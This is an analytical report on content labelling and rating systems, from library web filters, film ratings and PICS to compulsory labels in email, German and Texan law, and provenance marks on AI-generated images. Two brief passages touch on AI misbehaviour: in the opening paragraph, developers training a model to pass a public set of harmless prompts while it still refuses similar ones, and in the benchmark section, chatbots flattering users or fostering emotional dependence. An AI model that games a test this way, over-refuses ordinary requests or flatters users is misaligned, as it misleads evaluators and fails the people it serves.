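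Fixing the errors on a published list doesn't show that a filter has become more accurate, because the pages Edelman never tested may be as badly sorted as before. AI developers can similarly train a model to answer a public set of harmless prompts while it still refuses others like them. Drawing a new random sample for each test would guard against this. Publishing a filter's complete block list would let outsiders draw such samples, but it would also give competitors the company's work and teenagers a directory of pornography.

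Appeals alone catch few of the errors. The Open Rights Group, which built a public tool for checking whether British filters block a site, has indexed over 35 million websites and found more than 760,000 blocked. Its 2019 research drew on 1,881 unblocking requests made through the tool over about two years. Most of the blocks may be correct, but they far outnumber the requests. A site's owner also has more reason to appeal than a visitor who can go to another site.

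The Supreme Court nevertheless relied on a kind of appeal when it upheld CIPA in 2003. The ACLU's *Supreme Court Rules on Web Blocking Case* explained that adults in a library can insist that staff turn the filter off. This remedy covers every type of overblocking, but patrons have to know that the filter is the problem and be willing to ask a librarian. The ruling offered no comparable assurance to teenagers, whose searches for sexual health information the filters had blocked most often.

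## Who controls the categories, and who gains?

A library user can ask staff to turn a filter off, but has no say in its categories. Similarly, parents using RSAC or SafeSurf ratings could choose any level, but only within categories those organizations had drawn up. RSAC counted calling a police officer a "pig" as level 3 language, according to Lasica's *Ratings for news sites?* (1997). Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Internet Content Rating and Labelling Systems* (2001) noted that SafeSurf, RSAC's main rival, listed homosexual themes separately from heterosexual ones. A parent could therefore block only the gay material.

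### What would count as capture?

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people blame capture for almost every failure of regulation. Under their stricter definition, reproduced in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation is captured when an industry deliberately and repeatedly steers it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own.

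Film ratings don't fit the idea of regulatory capture neatly, because the industry never had to take them over. The studios' trade association, the MPA, set up the ratings and still runs them, and it says that fees from the companies that submit films pay for the rating board. This is ordinary self-regulation, which becomes capture if the studios divert the ratings from their stated purpose.

Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests measuring the public interest by the intent of the law. A private rating system has no law behind it, but the organization that runs it usually makes a promise. The MPA promises that its raters judge films as a majority of American parents would. Evidence of capture would therefore be ratings that differ from parents' judgement in ways that help the industry or its biggest firms, plus some sign that those firms caused the difference.

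An industry's motive and opportunity to influence a regulator don't prove that it did. Historians of regulation often quote an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected it to adopt the railways' point of view. Carpenter and Moss point out that this was only an interested observer's prediction, not proof that the commission ever did so.

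The Production Code shows that the people who control a system may not be the ones whose values it enforces. *Not Yet Rated* (Piepenburg, 2018) describes how the five largest film companies owned 70% of the first-run cinemas in major cities and agreed to show only films that the Code's administrators had approved. An independent producer therefore needed approval from a body that belonged to its competitors. But a Catholic priest had drafted the Code, and the studios enforced it only loosely until a Catholic campaign threatened boycotts. *Moral Regulation and Cultural Production* compares American films with foreign ones and finds that, under the Code, main characters became less likely to be women or working class and the films' politics became more conservative. The studios avoided boycotts and more government censorship, while the campaigners got films closer to their views.

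### Do the big studios get milder ratings?

*The Ratings Game* (2011), by David Waguespack and Olav Sorenson, is the best test of favouritism in the modern ratings. Comparing ratings alone couldn't show favouritism, because independent films might really contain more sex and violence. Waguespack and Sorenson therefore measured content using a source outside the MPA, Kids-in-Mind, a website that describes films in detail for parents and scores them.

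They found that films from the association's members got milder ratings than independent films with the same level of content. Films with well-connected producers and directors also got milder ratings, while directors with a history of R-rated films got stricter ones. Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or not PG?* reports that the study covered 2,404 films, and that big-studio films on the borderline between PG-13 and R were 26% less likely to get an R than independent ones. For example, if 50 of every 100 borderline independent films got an R, 37 of every 100 from the big studios would.

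Sorenson gave a larger figure in *New Research Finds Bias in Hollywood’s Parental Guidance Ratings for Movies* (University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2010), saying that a film with moderate sex and violence might be twice as likely to get an R if an independent company distributed it. The two figures needn't conflict, because few milder films get an R, so a few extra R ratings can be a large proportional increase.

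In the same sample, films rated PG or PG-13 earned 76% more at the box office than R-rated films. This gap overstates what a studio gains from a milder rating, because R-rated films differ in other ways too. In *The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings*, which covers nine countries, Leenders and Eliashberg (2011) controlled for budget, stars, genre and number of screens. They found that stricter ratings were associated with weaker opening weekends but had no clear effect on total box office revenue.

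Waguespack and Sorenson suggested three reasons for the gap: the studios' power, the reputation of famous film-makers, and typecasting of directors by their earlier work. Only the first could be capture. A rater who is lenient because James Cameron is famous is biased, but no studio has influenced that rater. Well-connected directors also had an advantage, which suggests that fame matters as well as membership of the association.

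Experience is another possible explanation. Sorenson described the game as getting the most explicit material into a film without triggering an R. Big studios have done this many times, and at least one company sells advice on handling the ratings process. A studio that knows exactly where the thresholds are can stay just below them, and its film may have the same Kids-in-Mind score as a less experienced studio's film that got an R.

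Some independent distributors may even want an R rating. Kraft and Rao (2024), in *Signaling Quality via Demand Lockout*, argue that turning away teenagers can signal quality, because it pays only if the adults who come recommend the film to others. They used subtitles to estimate how close each film was to an R, then compared R and PG-13 films with similar estimates. Distributors were more likely to seek an R when the signal was worth more. In their model, the signal is worth more when advertising is expensive, so a distributor with little money for advertising might keep an R that a big studio would edit away. However, subtitles don't record violence without dialogue, so films with similar estimates may be quite different on screen.

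Sorenson's own example of unfairness is weak. He thought *Lost in Translation*, rated R, was no more risqué than *Must Love Dogs*, a PG-13 film from Warner Brothers. But Focus Features, which distributed *Lost in Translation* in America, belonged to Universal, another big studio. The statistics are much better evidence. They give independents good reason to complain, though they can't show whether the studios caused the gap.

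Leenders and Eliashberg also tested whether rating boards are more lenient when the industry has a role in them, and found no sign of it. After allowing for other differences, the four countries with such a role (the United States, Britain, France and Germany) were slightly stricter than the other five, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Nine countries are too few for a strong test, and the study's most dramatic result, that boards with experts set age limits about eight years lower, depends entirely on France and Italy. A board can also be strict with everyone and still favour its members, so the finding on industry involvement doesn't contradict Waguespack and Sorenson's.

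### Did the ratings become more lenient?

Favouring some firms over others is only one way for a board to serve the industry. It could also relax its standards for everyone. Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota, who worked together at the Harvard School of Public Health, looked for this in 1,906 films released from 1992 to 2003. They compared the films' ratings with content descriptions from Kids-in-Mind and a similar website, Screen It!. Harvard Gazette's *Study finds ‘ratings creep’* (2004) lists the ratings that accounted for most of the increase in each kind of content:

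| Content | Ratings where it increased |
|---|---|
| Violence | PG, PG-13 |
| Sex | PG, PG-13, R |
| Profanity | PG-13, R |

The study concluded that some PG-13 films of 2003 might have been rated R in 1992. Jack Valenti, who still ran the MPAA, called it "deeply flawed" because it assumed that society's standards had not changed (Esensten, *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*). His objection is reasonable, because if the board promises to judge as parents would, its ratings ought to change when parents' standards do.

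Adding up violent content also misses things parents care about. The study found less violence in *The Santa Clause*, rated PG in 1994, than in its G-rated 2002 sequel. A critic quoted in National Catholic Register's *'Ratings Creep'* replied that the original had mildly risqué jokes and a story about divorce, which could upset a child more than anything in the sequel.

A later study makes Valenti's explanation less convincing. *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* examined 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006 and found that the ratings had become more lenient about violence but not about sex. Violent films that would once have been rated R increasingly got a PG-13. If Valenti was right, parents must have relaxed about violence but not about sex. The studios' wish for bigger audiences doesn't explain the difference either, since an R for sex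 keeps out the same teenagers as an R for violence. Perhaps the board heard more complaints about sex than about violence.

The two studies disagree about sexual content, possibly because one covered only the biggest hits. To tell whether the board became more lenient or parents' standards changed, researchers would need parents' ratings of the same films from both periods. CARA's *American Parents Views on Movie Ratings 2025* (2026) reports that parents find the ratings accurate, but satisfaction surveys like this one don't settle the question, because parents learn what to expect from a PG-13 film by watching films the board has rated PG-13.

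### Who decides what is news?

In 1997 the largest American news publishers had a chance to control a category themselves. MSNBC had begun rating its news site with RSACi in late 1996, but its editors had to review every story, and readers asked how a report about a bombing could score 0 for violence. MSNBC stopped rating the site in March 1997. Without a label, however, a news site would be blocked by any browser set to reject unrated pages.

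The Internet Content Coalition, a trade group that included the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and NBC, proposed a fifth category called "news". A news site would not need to rate its stories for sex or violence, and each family could choose to allow all news sites or none. RSAC's board liked the idea, and Microsoft gave preliminary approval to add it to Internet Explorer.

RSAC then gave the coalition the job of defining a news site. In July, RSAC's director, Stephen Balkam, said that publishers would apply through RSAC's website, the coalition would decide whether they qualified, and a joint committee of the two bodies would hear appeals. He expected "legitimate, objective news" to qualify, but not magazines of analysis and opinion such as Salon and Slate, and certainly not a publication called the "Nazi News".

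Large publishers would therefore have judged their smaller competitors. A site they rejected would have had to rate its own war reports for violence or go unrated. Lasica (1997) raised this danger in *The Censor Police*, published in Salon, which had an obvious stake in the matter.

The big publishers stopped this arrangement, which suggests that industry control does not always lead to capture. Time Inc. announced in August that it would not rate its sites, and said that any standard for news would endanger press freedom. Paul Steiger, the Wall Street Journal's managing editor, would accept a news label only if sites could award it to themselves. Self-awarded labels would have removed the need for a judge, but they would also have let a pornography site call itself news to get past the filter.

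On 28 August, representatives of about 25 news organisations voted almost unanimously to drop the label and oppose any ratings for news sites. The Journal had removed the ratings from its own site by the next day. Neil Budde, who had chaired the coalition's committee on the label, admitted that sites had a short-term economic interest in rating themselves. Some editors feared that an official definition of news would amount to licensing journalism, and that concern mattered more to them than an advantage over Salon.

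One insider told Lasica that web editors had agreed to the plan before their bosses overruled them. The coalition's membership list did not change when this happened, so no one could have predicted the outcome from it.

### A tool for parents or for censors?

Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, had a more basic objection to PICS, which he called "the devil". He argued that an employer's server, an internet provider or a national government can read the same labels as a parent's browser and block a page before it reaches the reader, who may never learn that it exists. With a common format, publishers do much of the work that a censor would otherwise have to do to find and classify pages, and the censor can use the same software to act on its own labels.

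W3C made this easier in December 1997 when it endorsed PICSRules, a standard way to write filter settings, such as "block every page without a label". A parent could import settings from an organisation they trusted, but a government could also write one set of rules for every internet provider to load. Electronic Frontiers Australia helped civil liberties groups object. Tim Berners-Lee, W3C's director, responded with comments on the philosophy behind PICSRules, but these did not satisfy the objectors.

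The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected to self-labelling even without a censor, arguing that asking people to rate what they published online was as offensive as asking a magazine to rate every article. *The Price of PICS* (Bohorquez, 1999) gives the example of Jonathan Wallace, who had published *An Auschwitz Alphabet*, a web page about Nazi experiments on prisoners. Wallace wanted children studying the Holocaust to be able to read it. If he left it unrated, some browsers would block it, and if he rated its nudity honestly, it would be grouped with pornography. The paper exaggerates in saying that most browsers were set to block unrated sites. Microsoft's ratings filter did nothing until a parent turned it on, though Wallace did face this dilemma with families that had done so.

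According to Bohorquez, the law professor Jonathan Weinberg argued that each rating service's categories reflect its own values, and that both self-labelling and third-party labels confine speech to categories the designer picked. This is true even if only parents use the filter.

Paul Resnick replied that PICS, unlike a ban, left control with users, and he expected hundreds of rating systems to compete. In a July 1997 white paper, the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly presented filters as a way for responsible parents to protect their own children. By its count, internet providers that served 85% of users already offered some kind of filter.

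These replies explain why families might prefer PICS to a ban, but they don't address Lessig's worry about what other people could do with it. The industry wasn't offering to limit it to families, either. When Lasica asked why nobody designed a filter that worked only on the user's own computer, Balkam said that employers had good reason to stop staff from looking at pornography. He compared blaming the technology for censorship to blaming electricity for electrocutions. Netscape's policy counsel said that China and Singapore had a right to filter if they chose.

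American courts offered little protection against any of this, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not software companies. Bohorquez argued that the Clinton administration had encouraged PICS so strongly that a court might treat it as government action, and that antitrust law might also apply. The antitrust argument had a precedent of sorts, because the Supreme Court's 1948 antitrust ruling against the film studios had separated them from the cinemas that enforced the Production Code. But PICS never became important enough for anyone to test either theory.

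As Lessig predicted, filtering spread beyond the home, to American schools and libraries, British internet providers and the Chinese government. But these filters relied mainly on lists of addresses and automatic analysis of pages, not on the PICS labels he had expected. They also hid health information and unpopular minorities, as some had feared.

Other predictions failed along with PICS. Officials in Australia and Britain considered compulsory rating in 1996 and 1997, but neither country had imposed it by 2001. Unrated sites did not become obscure, because so few families blocked them. The hundreds of rating systems Resnick predicted never appeared. In July 1997 Lasica could find only three, and some of the early third-party services seem to have closed within a few years. So the history of PICS can't show whether competition among labellers would have kept them honest, or whether governments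 would have abused labels that covered most of the web.

### Neutral questions and a self-serving tag

ICRA at first called its labels "neutral and objective" but later dropped the words, which were hard to defend. A publisher could answer some of the questions objectively, but the choice of questions was a judgement about what ought to worry parents. RSACi had asked about nudity but not about gambling, drugs, religious cults or bomb recipes, as Electronic Frontiers Australia complained. ICRA added gambling, which changed that judgement but did not make the list more neutral.

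The adult industry never claimed to be neutral, and it designed the RTA tag partly to fend off stricter laws. Judged by motive, the tag looks more like capture than anything in the film ratings does.

But the tag serves its stated purpose. A parent who wants to keep pornography off a child's computer rarely needs to know which kind a site has, so the tag's lack of detail matters little to that parent. People who wanted stronger laws lost out, and whether that harmed the public depends on whether those laws would have been good ones. An industry can write a useful label about itself when it wants the same thing as the people who use the label. Adult sites and parents both want children kept out, but film studios want teenagers in the audience, so independent checks matter more for film ratings.

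### Who writes the AI labels?

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a company that verifies photographs, founded C2PA in 2021. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon later joined its steering committee. Several of the companies that oversee the standard therefore make the AI tools whose output it is supposed to mark. They have an opportunity to shape it in their favour, but that isn't evidence that they have done so, and the standard would be worthless if they refused to use it.

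A better place to look for bias is in whose C2PA marks get recognised. Each mark carries a digital signature, and software has to decide which signers to trust. If a small camera maker or an open-source developer found it harder to get onto the list of trusted signers than a steering committee member with equally good security, that would resemble the gap Waguespack and Sorenson found between independent and studio films. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

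MLCommons, a consortium best known for tests of how fast computers run AI, published twelve hazard categories with its AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024. The working group behind the benchmark included staff from Google, Microsoft, Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm, as well as academics and people from civil society. Google and Microsoft also make the kind of models that the benchmark grades.

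The twelve categories include violent crime, hate, self-harm and child sexual exploitation, which no developer wants associated with its product. None covers flattering users or making them emotionally dependent on a chatbot, although a company might profit from both because they keep people talking. That omission suits developers, but it may also exist because the first version tested single answers, and dependence builds up over many conversations. Capture would be a more plausible explanation if the working group had a practical test for dependence and its company members blocked it.

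The European Commission gave companies a different role in its code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Independent experts led the drafting, which began in November 2025, and AI companies, academics and civil society groups commented on the text but did not vote on it. Comparing successive drafts with companies' comments would therefore measure their influence better than counting company seats. A weaker requirement in the next draft could mean that companies had pressured the experts or pointed out a real technical problem. The experts' reasons for each change, and comments from groups that wanted to keep the requirement, would help to tell which.

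## What did compulsory labels achieve before AI?

A law can make publishers label their work even if they gain nothing by it, so compulsory labeling appears to solve the low uptake that made ICRA fail. Governments have tried compulsory labels on email, German websites, school library books and pornography sites.

### A warning in the subject line

In 2003 the US Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which regulates commercial email, and told the FTC to choose a label for sexual messages. From 19 May 2004, senders had to put "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT:" in the subject line. They also had to use what the FTC (2004) called an electronic "brown paper wrapper", so that anyone who opened the message would at first see only the label, the sender's postal address, a way to refuse further emails and instructions for reaching the sexual material. The rule didn't cover email to people who had agreed in advance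 to receive it.

Any email program could filter on a fixed phrase like this, and breaking the rule carried penalties. *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (FTC, 2005) reports that the FTC had announced nine cases by the end of 2005, and that settlements in four of them came to more than $1.1 million. The Justice Department had also criminally charged four people over obscene spam. Microsoft had filed seven lawsuits, according to Internet News' *Fighting to Keep Smut-Spam in a Brown Wrapper* (2004).

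The FTC knew of no reliable statistics on compliance. Its best figure came from one large internet provider, which examined two months of unfiltered sexual email in 2005 and found that 25% carried the label. Some of the unlabeled email may have gone to people who had agreed to receive it, but most was probably illegal.

Pornographic email did become much rarer. At one large provider, it fell from 23% of incoming email in early 2004 to 6% a year later. The FTC kept the providers' names confidential, but if the labeling rate came from the same provider, then of every 1,000 emails, 230 were sexual before the rule and 60 afterwards, and only 15 of those 60 had the label. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer such messages being sent. The FTC thought that prosecutions and better filters had probably both helped. Many email programs had also begun to hide pictures in suspected spam,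 which gave recipients much of the wrapper's protection without the sender's cooperation.

Spammers are hard to trace, so the FTC also pursued the businesses that profited from their messages. The seven cases it announced in July 2005 were all against companies that paid others to send email for them. The four settlements averaged at least $275,000. A company that saw a 1% chance of paying that much would still expect to gain by omitting the label if the label cost it more than $2,750 in sales.

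### Would lawbreakers label?

Congress had also asked the FTC whether all commercial email should carry a label such as "ADV". Twenty states had required email labels, some only for sexual messages, before the federal Act overrode their laws. The FTC's *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005) advised against a national labeling requirement.

State laws requiring "ADV" in email subject lines achieved little. Only 2% of the emails in a sample the FTC studied in 2003 had the label. That figure doesn't measure compliance, because only five states had such laws in force and a sender can't tell from an email address where somebody lives. But the states hardly enforced the laws. California won the only successful case, and the $2 million penalty also covered many other violations. Missouri tried to sue twice but couldn't deliver the court papers to the defendants. Of six internet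 providers the FTC asked, only United Online was sure it had used the label in its filters.

The FTC's main argument was that fraudsters who already break several laws will not obey a labelling law either. Suppose someone receives 100 email advertisements, 20 from honest firms and 80 from crooks, and only the honest firms label theirs. A filter that deletes labelled email removes the 20 and delivers the 80. The label would not help investigators catch anyone either, because they could already see that most spam was illegal. They struggled to identify and locate the sender, then prove responsibility and collect the money.

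One of the five commissioners, Jon Leibowitz, dissented. He thought Congress had wanted to let people sort ordinary advertising, which honest firms would have labelled. As evidence, he noted that the opposition had come from legitimate marketers, who feared that nobody would read email marked "ADV". Filters were also catching more of the fraud, so honest advertising made up a growing share of what reached people's inboxes.

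Leibowitz, who called the label a "modest tool", was right that a label can help sort email from everyone else even if criminals ignore it. But if providers didn't filter on it, each person would have had to set up a rule in their own email program, and parents' neglect of the V-chip suggests that few would have done so.

South Korea did impose a general label in 2001. Senders had to write "ADV" in Korean characters, and many responded with variants such as "A*D*V*", which a person could read but a simple filter would miss. Parliament banned the variants in 2002 and later that year also required an "@" sign, because the volume of spam had not fallen. The FTC knew of no study of whether the sign worked. Japan required a label of five characters and a star from 2002, and spam there doesn't seem to have decreased either.

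### Germany's reward for labelling

German law gives websites a reason to label. Under the *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag* (2025), a 2002 treaty between the German states, anyone who publishes material that could harm children's development must make sure that children of the affected ages don't normally see it. A site can do this by using a technical barrier such as a PIN, restricting the material to certain hours, as television does, or adding an age label that approved filtering software can read.

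The label is usually a small file called age-de.xml, which the site's owner puts in the server's main directory. JusProg's *The age.xml / age-de.xml label* explains that the file can give one age for the whole site and different ages for individual pages, using the German film rating levels of 0, 6, 12, 16 and 18. JusProg, a German association, makes free filtering software that reads the file but also uses its own constantly updated lists of rated sites and any exceptions parents have entered. The software therefore avoids the all-or-nothing choice that severely limited ICRA's filters.

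Suppose a broadcaster wants to put a film rated 16 on its website. With no label and no technical barrier, it can show the film only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Adding a label lets it show the film at any time, which adds 16 hours a day. For a film rated 18, the permitted hours start at 11 p.m., so a label adds 17 hours. Milder material has no fixed hours, so the label brings no such benefit.

The broadcaster meets its duty by labeling the film, even if no parent has installed the filtering software. A 12-year-old on an unfiltered computer can still watch it at noon. The law therefore rewards publishers for attaching labels, but the labels protect children only if parents use filters, and most don't. A label isn't enough for pornography, which a site may offer only to a closed group of users it has confirmed to be adults.

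The reward also depends on the software keeping its approval. In May 2019 the KJM, the commission that supervises youth protection in German media, declared JusProg's approval invalid. Sites that relied on their labels would have had to go back to time limits or technical barriers such as PINs and identity checks. A Berlin court suspended the decision a few months later.

Nobody seems to have published a count of sites with the label. JusProg's *Label Generator* lists almost all the German private broadcasters, YouTube and the newspaper site bild.de as users. JusProg promotes the label, so its list is not an independent audit, but ICRA could not have compiled as good a list from its own board members. It also makes sense that broadcasters would use the label, because they have many films and series rated 16 or 18 and lose viewers if they can show them only at night.

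The treaty also says that commercial and large providers should label their harmless pages if the cost is reasonable. These are the labels ICRA most needed. But labeling harmless pages doesn't extend the hours when a publisher may show them, and JusProg's list doesn't show how many such publishers have added a label.

### From websites to operating systems

A reform that took effect on 1 December 2025 gives new duties to companies that make operating systems for phones, computers and other devices. Each operating system that children commonly use must let a parent enter a child's age once, and the device will then run only apps that suit that age unless the parent unlocks others individually. The operating system's own app store must give every app an age rating that the device can read, produced by an automated rating system that the KJM has recognised.

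heise online's *Youth Protection* reported that the reform would bring in age ratings for websites as well as apps. But the new duties don't require a browser to read age-de.xml. Once a parent has set an age, the browser can be used only with search engines that have a safe search function, unless the parent unlocks others. Safe search removes pages from the results, but a child can still type in a site's address. The parent's other option is to block the browser completely.

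Apps that contain only news stay available at every age setting. In 1997, American publishers refused to let anyone define news for a similar purpose. In Germany the exemption is part of the law, but it applies only if there is a legitimate interest in the way the material is presented, so regulators have to make the kind of judgement that the American editors feared.

The KJM had until 1 December 2026 to decide which operating systems children commonly use. Under the treaty (*JMStV*), the duties start a year after it announces its decision, or up to three years after for systems already in production. Old devices that can't be updated are exempt. At a KJM event in October 2026, a Google representative called the plan impractical, and both Google's and Microsoft's speakers said parents should work out safety with their children. Tobias Schmid, representing the German media regulators, replied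 that lawmakers had stepped in because the industry had failed to solve the problem itself. *Jugendschutzkommission sieht Plattformen in der Pflicht* (Schmidt, 2026) reports the exchange.

Since June 2026, the reform has also required sites to display an age rating on the films, series and games they offer as their own content. Providers may choose the rating themselves, and the law does not require anyone to check it in advance.

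### Can a state make booksellers rate books?

American lawmakers have less freedom than German ones to require labels, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. But under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, the government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service, such as a calorie count, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

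In 2023 Texas passed a law that required booksellers to rate the books they sold to state schools. A book was "sexually explicit" if it described sex in a patently offensive way, and "sexually relevant" if it described sex in some other way. Schools could not buy sexually explicit books, and pupils needed a parent's consent to borrow sexually relevant ones. Material directly related to the required curriculum was exempt. Sellers also had to rate books they had already sold that schools still used. The state education agency could overrule a rating, and schools could not buy from a seller that refused to adopt the agency's rating.

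Two bookshops and several trade groups sued. One of the shops, Blue Willow in Houston, had annual sales of just over $1 million and estimated that rating the books it had already sold would cost between $4 million and $500 million. In *Book People v. Wong*, decided in January 2024, a federal appeals court kept the law's rating requirement on hold. The court rejected Texas's argument that the ratings would be the government's own speech, because the sellers would have had to write them and put their names to them. It also found the ratings "neither factual nor uncontroversial", because a seller had to weigh several factors, including community standards, to decide what was offensive. A district judge permanently blocked the requirement in October 2025.

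In 2006, another appeals court had similarly struck down an Illinois law that made shops put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games. These rulings don't make every compulsory content label unconstitutional. The email rule, for example, uses a federal definition that lists particular sexual acts, so a sender mostly has to know what a picture shows, not decide whether it is offensive. RSAC's categories would have been harder to defend, because levels such as "gratuitous violence" are matters of opinion. Courts now apply the same test to laws on AI disclosure.

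Texas lost a second labelling case over another 2023 law, which required pornography sites to check visitors' ages and display health warnings, including one that pornography "is proven to harm human brain development". The appeals court allowed the age checks but blocked the warnings because their medical claims were disputed. The Supreme Court upheld the age checks by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in June 2025. The warnings were not part of that appeal, so they stayed blocked.

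### Why some mandates work better

The table compares these duties on four points that could explain the results.

| Duty | Can the authorities find violators? | Does anything read the label? | What does the publisher gain? | Who has the duty? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on sexual email | Rarely the sender, sometimes the firm that paid | Any email filter could | Nothing | Every sender | 25% labelled at one provider |
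| "ADV" on advertising email | Rarely | Few providers' filters | Nothing, and perhaps fewer readers | Every sender in some states | 2% labelled in one sample |
| German website label | Usually, if the site is a German business | JusProg's software | 16 or 17 more hours a day for films rated 16 or 18 | Sites with such material, which have other options | Big broadcasters use it; no count |
| German app ratings | Yes | The device itself | Apps can reach children's devices | A few makers of operating systems | Not yet in force |
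| Texas book ratings | Yes | School staff | Sales to schools | Every seller, however small | Courts blocked it |

The email rules did badly on almost every point, so their failure can't show which weakness mattered most. Germany's website label is more informative. Sites can legally go without it, so fear of punishment can't be the only reason broadcasters adopted it. The extra hours it allows are a better explanation, just as small firms briefly added ICRA's labels to improve their search ranking. Broadcasters are also easy to find and have lawyers to tell them about the rule. The extra hours are worth less to a foreign site, which can ignore the time limits without much risk.

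Texas's book law might have produced many labels if the courts had allowed it, because sellers without ratings would have lost schools' business. Wal-Mart put similar pressure on game publishers in 1995, and could do so because the First Amendment doesn't restrict private retailers. An American government that wants ratings based on judgement must therefore rely on private gatekeepers to demand them. It can encourage this, as the Senate did with its hearings on games, but it has less power to require the ratings directly.

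Putting the duty on a few large firms makes enforcement easier but doesn't ensure that anyone uses what they provide. The V-chip was compulsory, but many parents never learned that they had one. The German reform addresses this by requiring devices to offer the parental setting when first switched on and again whenever the setting's functions change. Parents can still decline, but they will know that they have it.

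Texas's age-check requirement covers thousands of sites of very different sizes, and compliance has been uneven. Pornhub, too prominent to hide, stopped serving the state in 2024. But two months after the Supreme Court's ruling, most of the tagged adult sites that Minocha and colleagues checked by hand in Georgia and Texas still had no age check. Those sites could pick up visitors from the sites that obeyed the law.

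## Are AI outputs being labelled, and what do viewers make of the labels?

Most popular AI tools now put a machine-readable mark on the pictures and videos they make, partly because new laws require it. Viewers can't see most of these marks. They see a label only if the mark is still in the file when it is posted and the platform looks for that kind of mark and shows the result. In a test in September 2026, four large platforms labelled about three in five AI-generated uploads. Only a third of realistic fakes already circulating under keywords such as "war" and "trump" had a label.

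### From the generator to the screen

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company attaches two marks to a picture made with ChatGPT. The first is a Content Credential, a block of metadata in the C2PA format. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes how software builds one. The software writes short statements called assertions, for example that an AI model created the picture, then wraps them in a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. The record also includes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the picture's data. If anyone alters the picture, the hash no longer matches.

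A platform that receives the file can recalculate the hash, check the signature with OpenAI's public key, and look for OpenAI on a list of trusted signers. If these checks pass, the platform knows who issued the record and that nobody has changed the picture since. By contrast, browser companies declined to check signatures on PICS labels. C2PA acknowledges that even a valid credential doesn't show that a picture is truthful. For example, a correctly signed photograph can show a staged scene.

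The credential is stored alongside the picture, so it is easily lost. A screenshot copies the picture without the credential. Resizing the picture or converting it to another format can also break the credential, and anyone can delete it.

OpenAI's second mark, Google's SynthID watermark, is in the pixels. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how one neural network makes invisible changes to a finished picture and a second network checks for them. The first network doesn't depend on how the picture was made, so other companies can use it with their own generators. By October 2025, Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames.

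Gowal and colleagues tested the version that Google offers to partners on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday edit, such as compression and changes of colour. The detector found 99.98% of the watermarks after edits of random strength and 99.7% after the harshest ones. The best of seven other watermarks scored 90.6% and 83.4%. These are Google's results for its own product, and the edits weren't attempts to remove the mark. The researchers accept that no watermark can be perfectly secure against deliberate attacks, and aimed to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

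They had set the detector to raise a false alarm on about 0.1% of unmarked pictures. Suppose a platform used that setting to check a million pictures, 10,000 of them watermarked. It would find nearly all 10,000 and also flag about 990 unmarked pictures, so around 9% of its AI labels would be wrong.

Some companies use a simpler mark, a tag in the file's metadata. Meta AI's tag follows a vocabulary from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The tag has no signature, so anyone can add or delete it.

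Each step between the generator and the viewer can fail:

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The tool adds a credential, watermark or tag | Some tools add nothing a machine can read |
| Editing and sharing | The mark stays in the file | Screenshots and conversions lose metadata, and attackers can damage a watermark |
| Upload | The platform finds the mark | It reads another format, or another version of the same one |
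| Display | The viewer sees a label | The platform keeps the information to itself, or puts it in a description that viewers must open |
| Download | The mark stays in the saved copy | The platform has stripped it, so the next platform finds nothing |

People can also check a file themselves if the company whose AI tool made it offers a public detector. If OpenAI's detector finds no mark, it gives no verdict, because somebody may have removed the mark. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked for detectors from 13 companies with widely used AI tools. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven didn't appear to have one. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

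### Ten tools and four platforms

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit of the whole process. On 21 September 2026, the researchers prompted ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools produced only one of the two, which left 17 files to audit. Nine of the ten tools added a machine-readable mark. This is encouraging, but people who want to deceive others may choose less popular tools that add none.

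They then posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, which accepted only the videos, and waited 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads:

| Tool | Machine-readable marks | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | C2PA, SynthID | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Grok | C2PA | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| CapCut | C2PA | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
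| HappyHorse | Plain tag | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Meta AI | Plain tag | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | – |
| Runway | C2PA, SynthID | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | – |
| OpenAI | C2PA, and SynthID on the image | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Adobe | C2PA | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Luma | None | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Kling AI | Plain tag | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
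| **Total** | | **14 of 17** | **10 of 17** | **7 of 17** | **5 of 8** |

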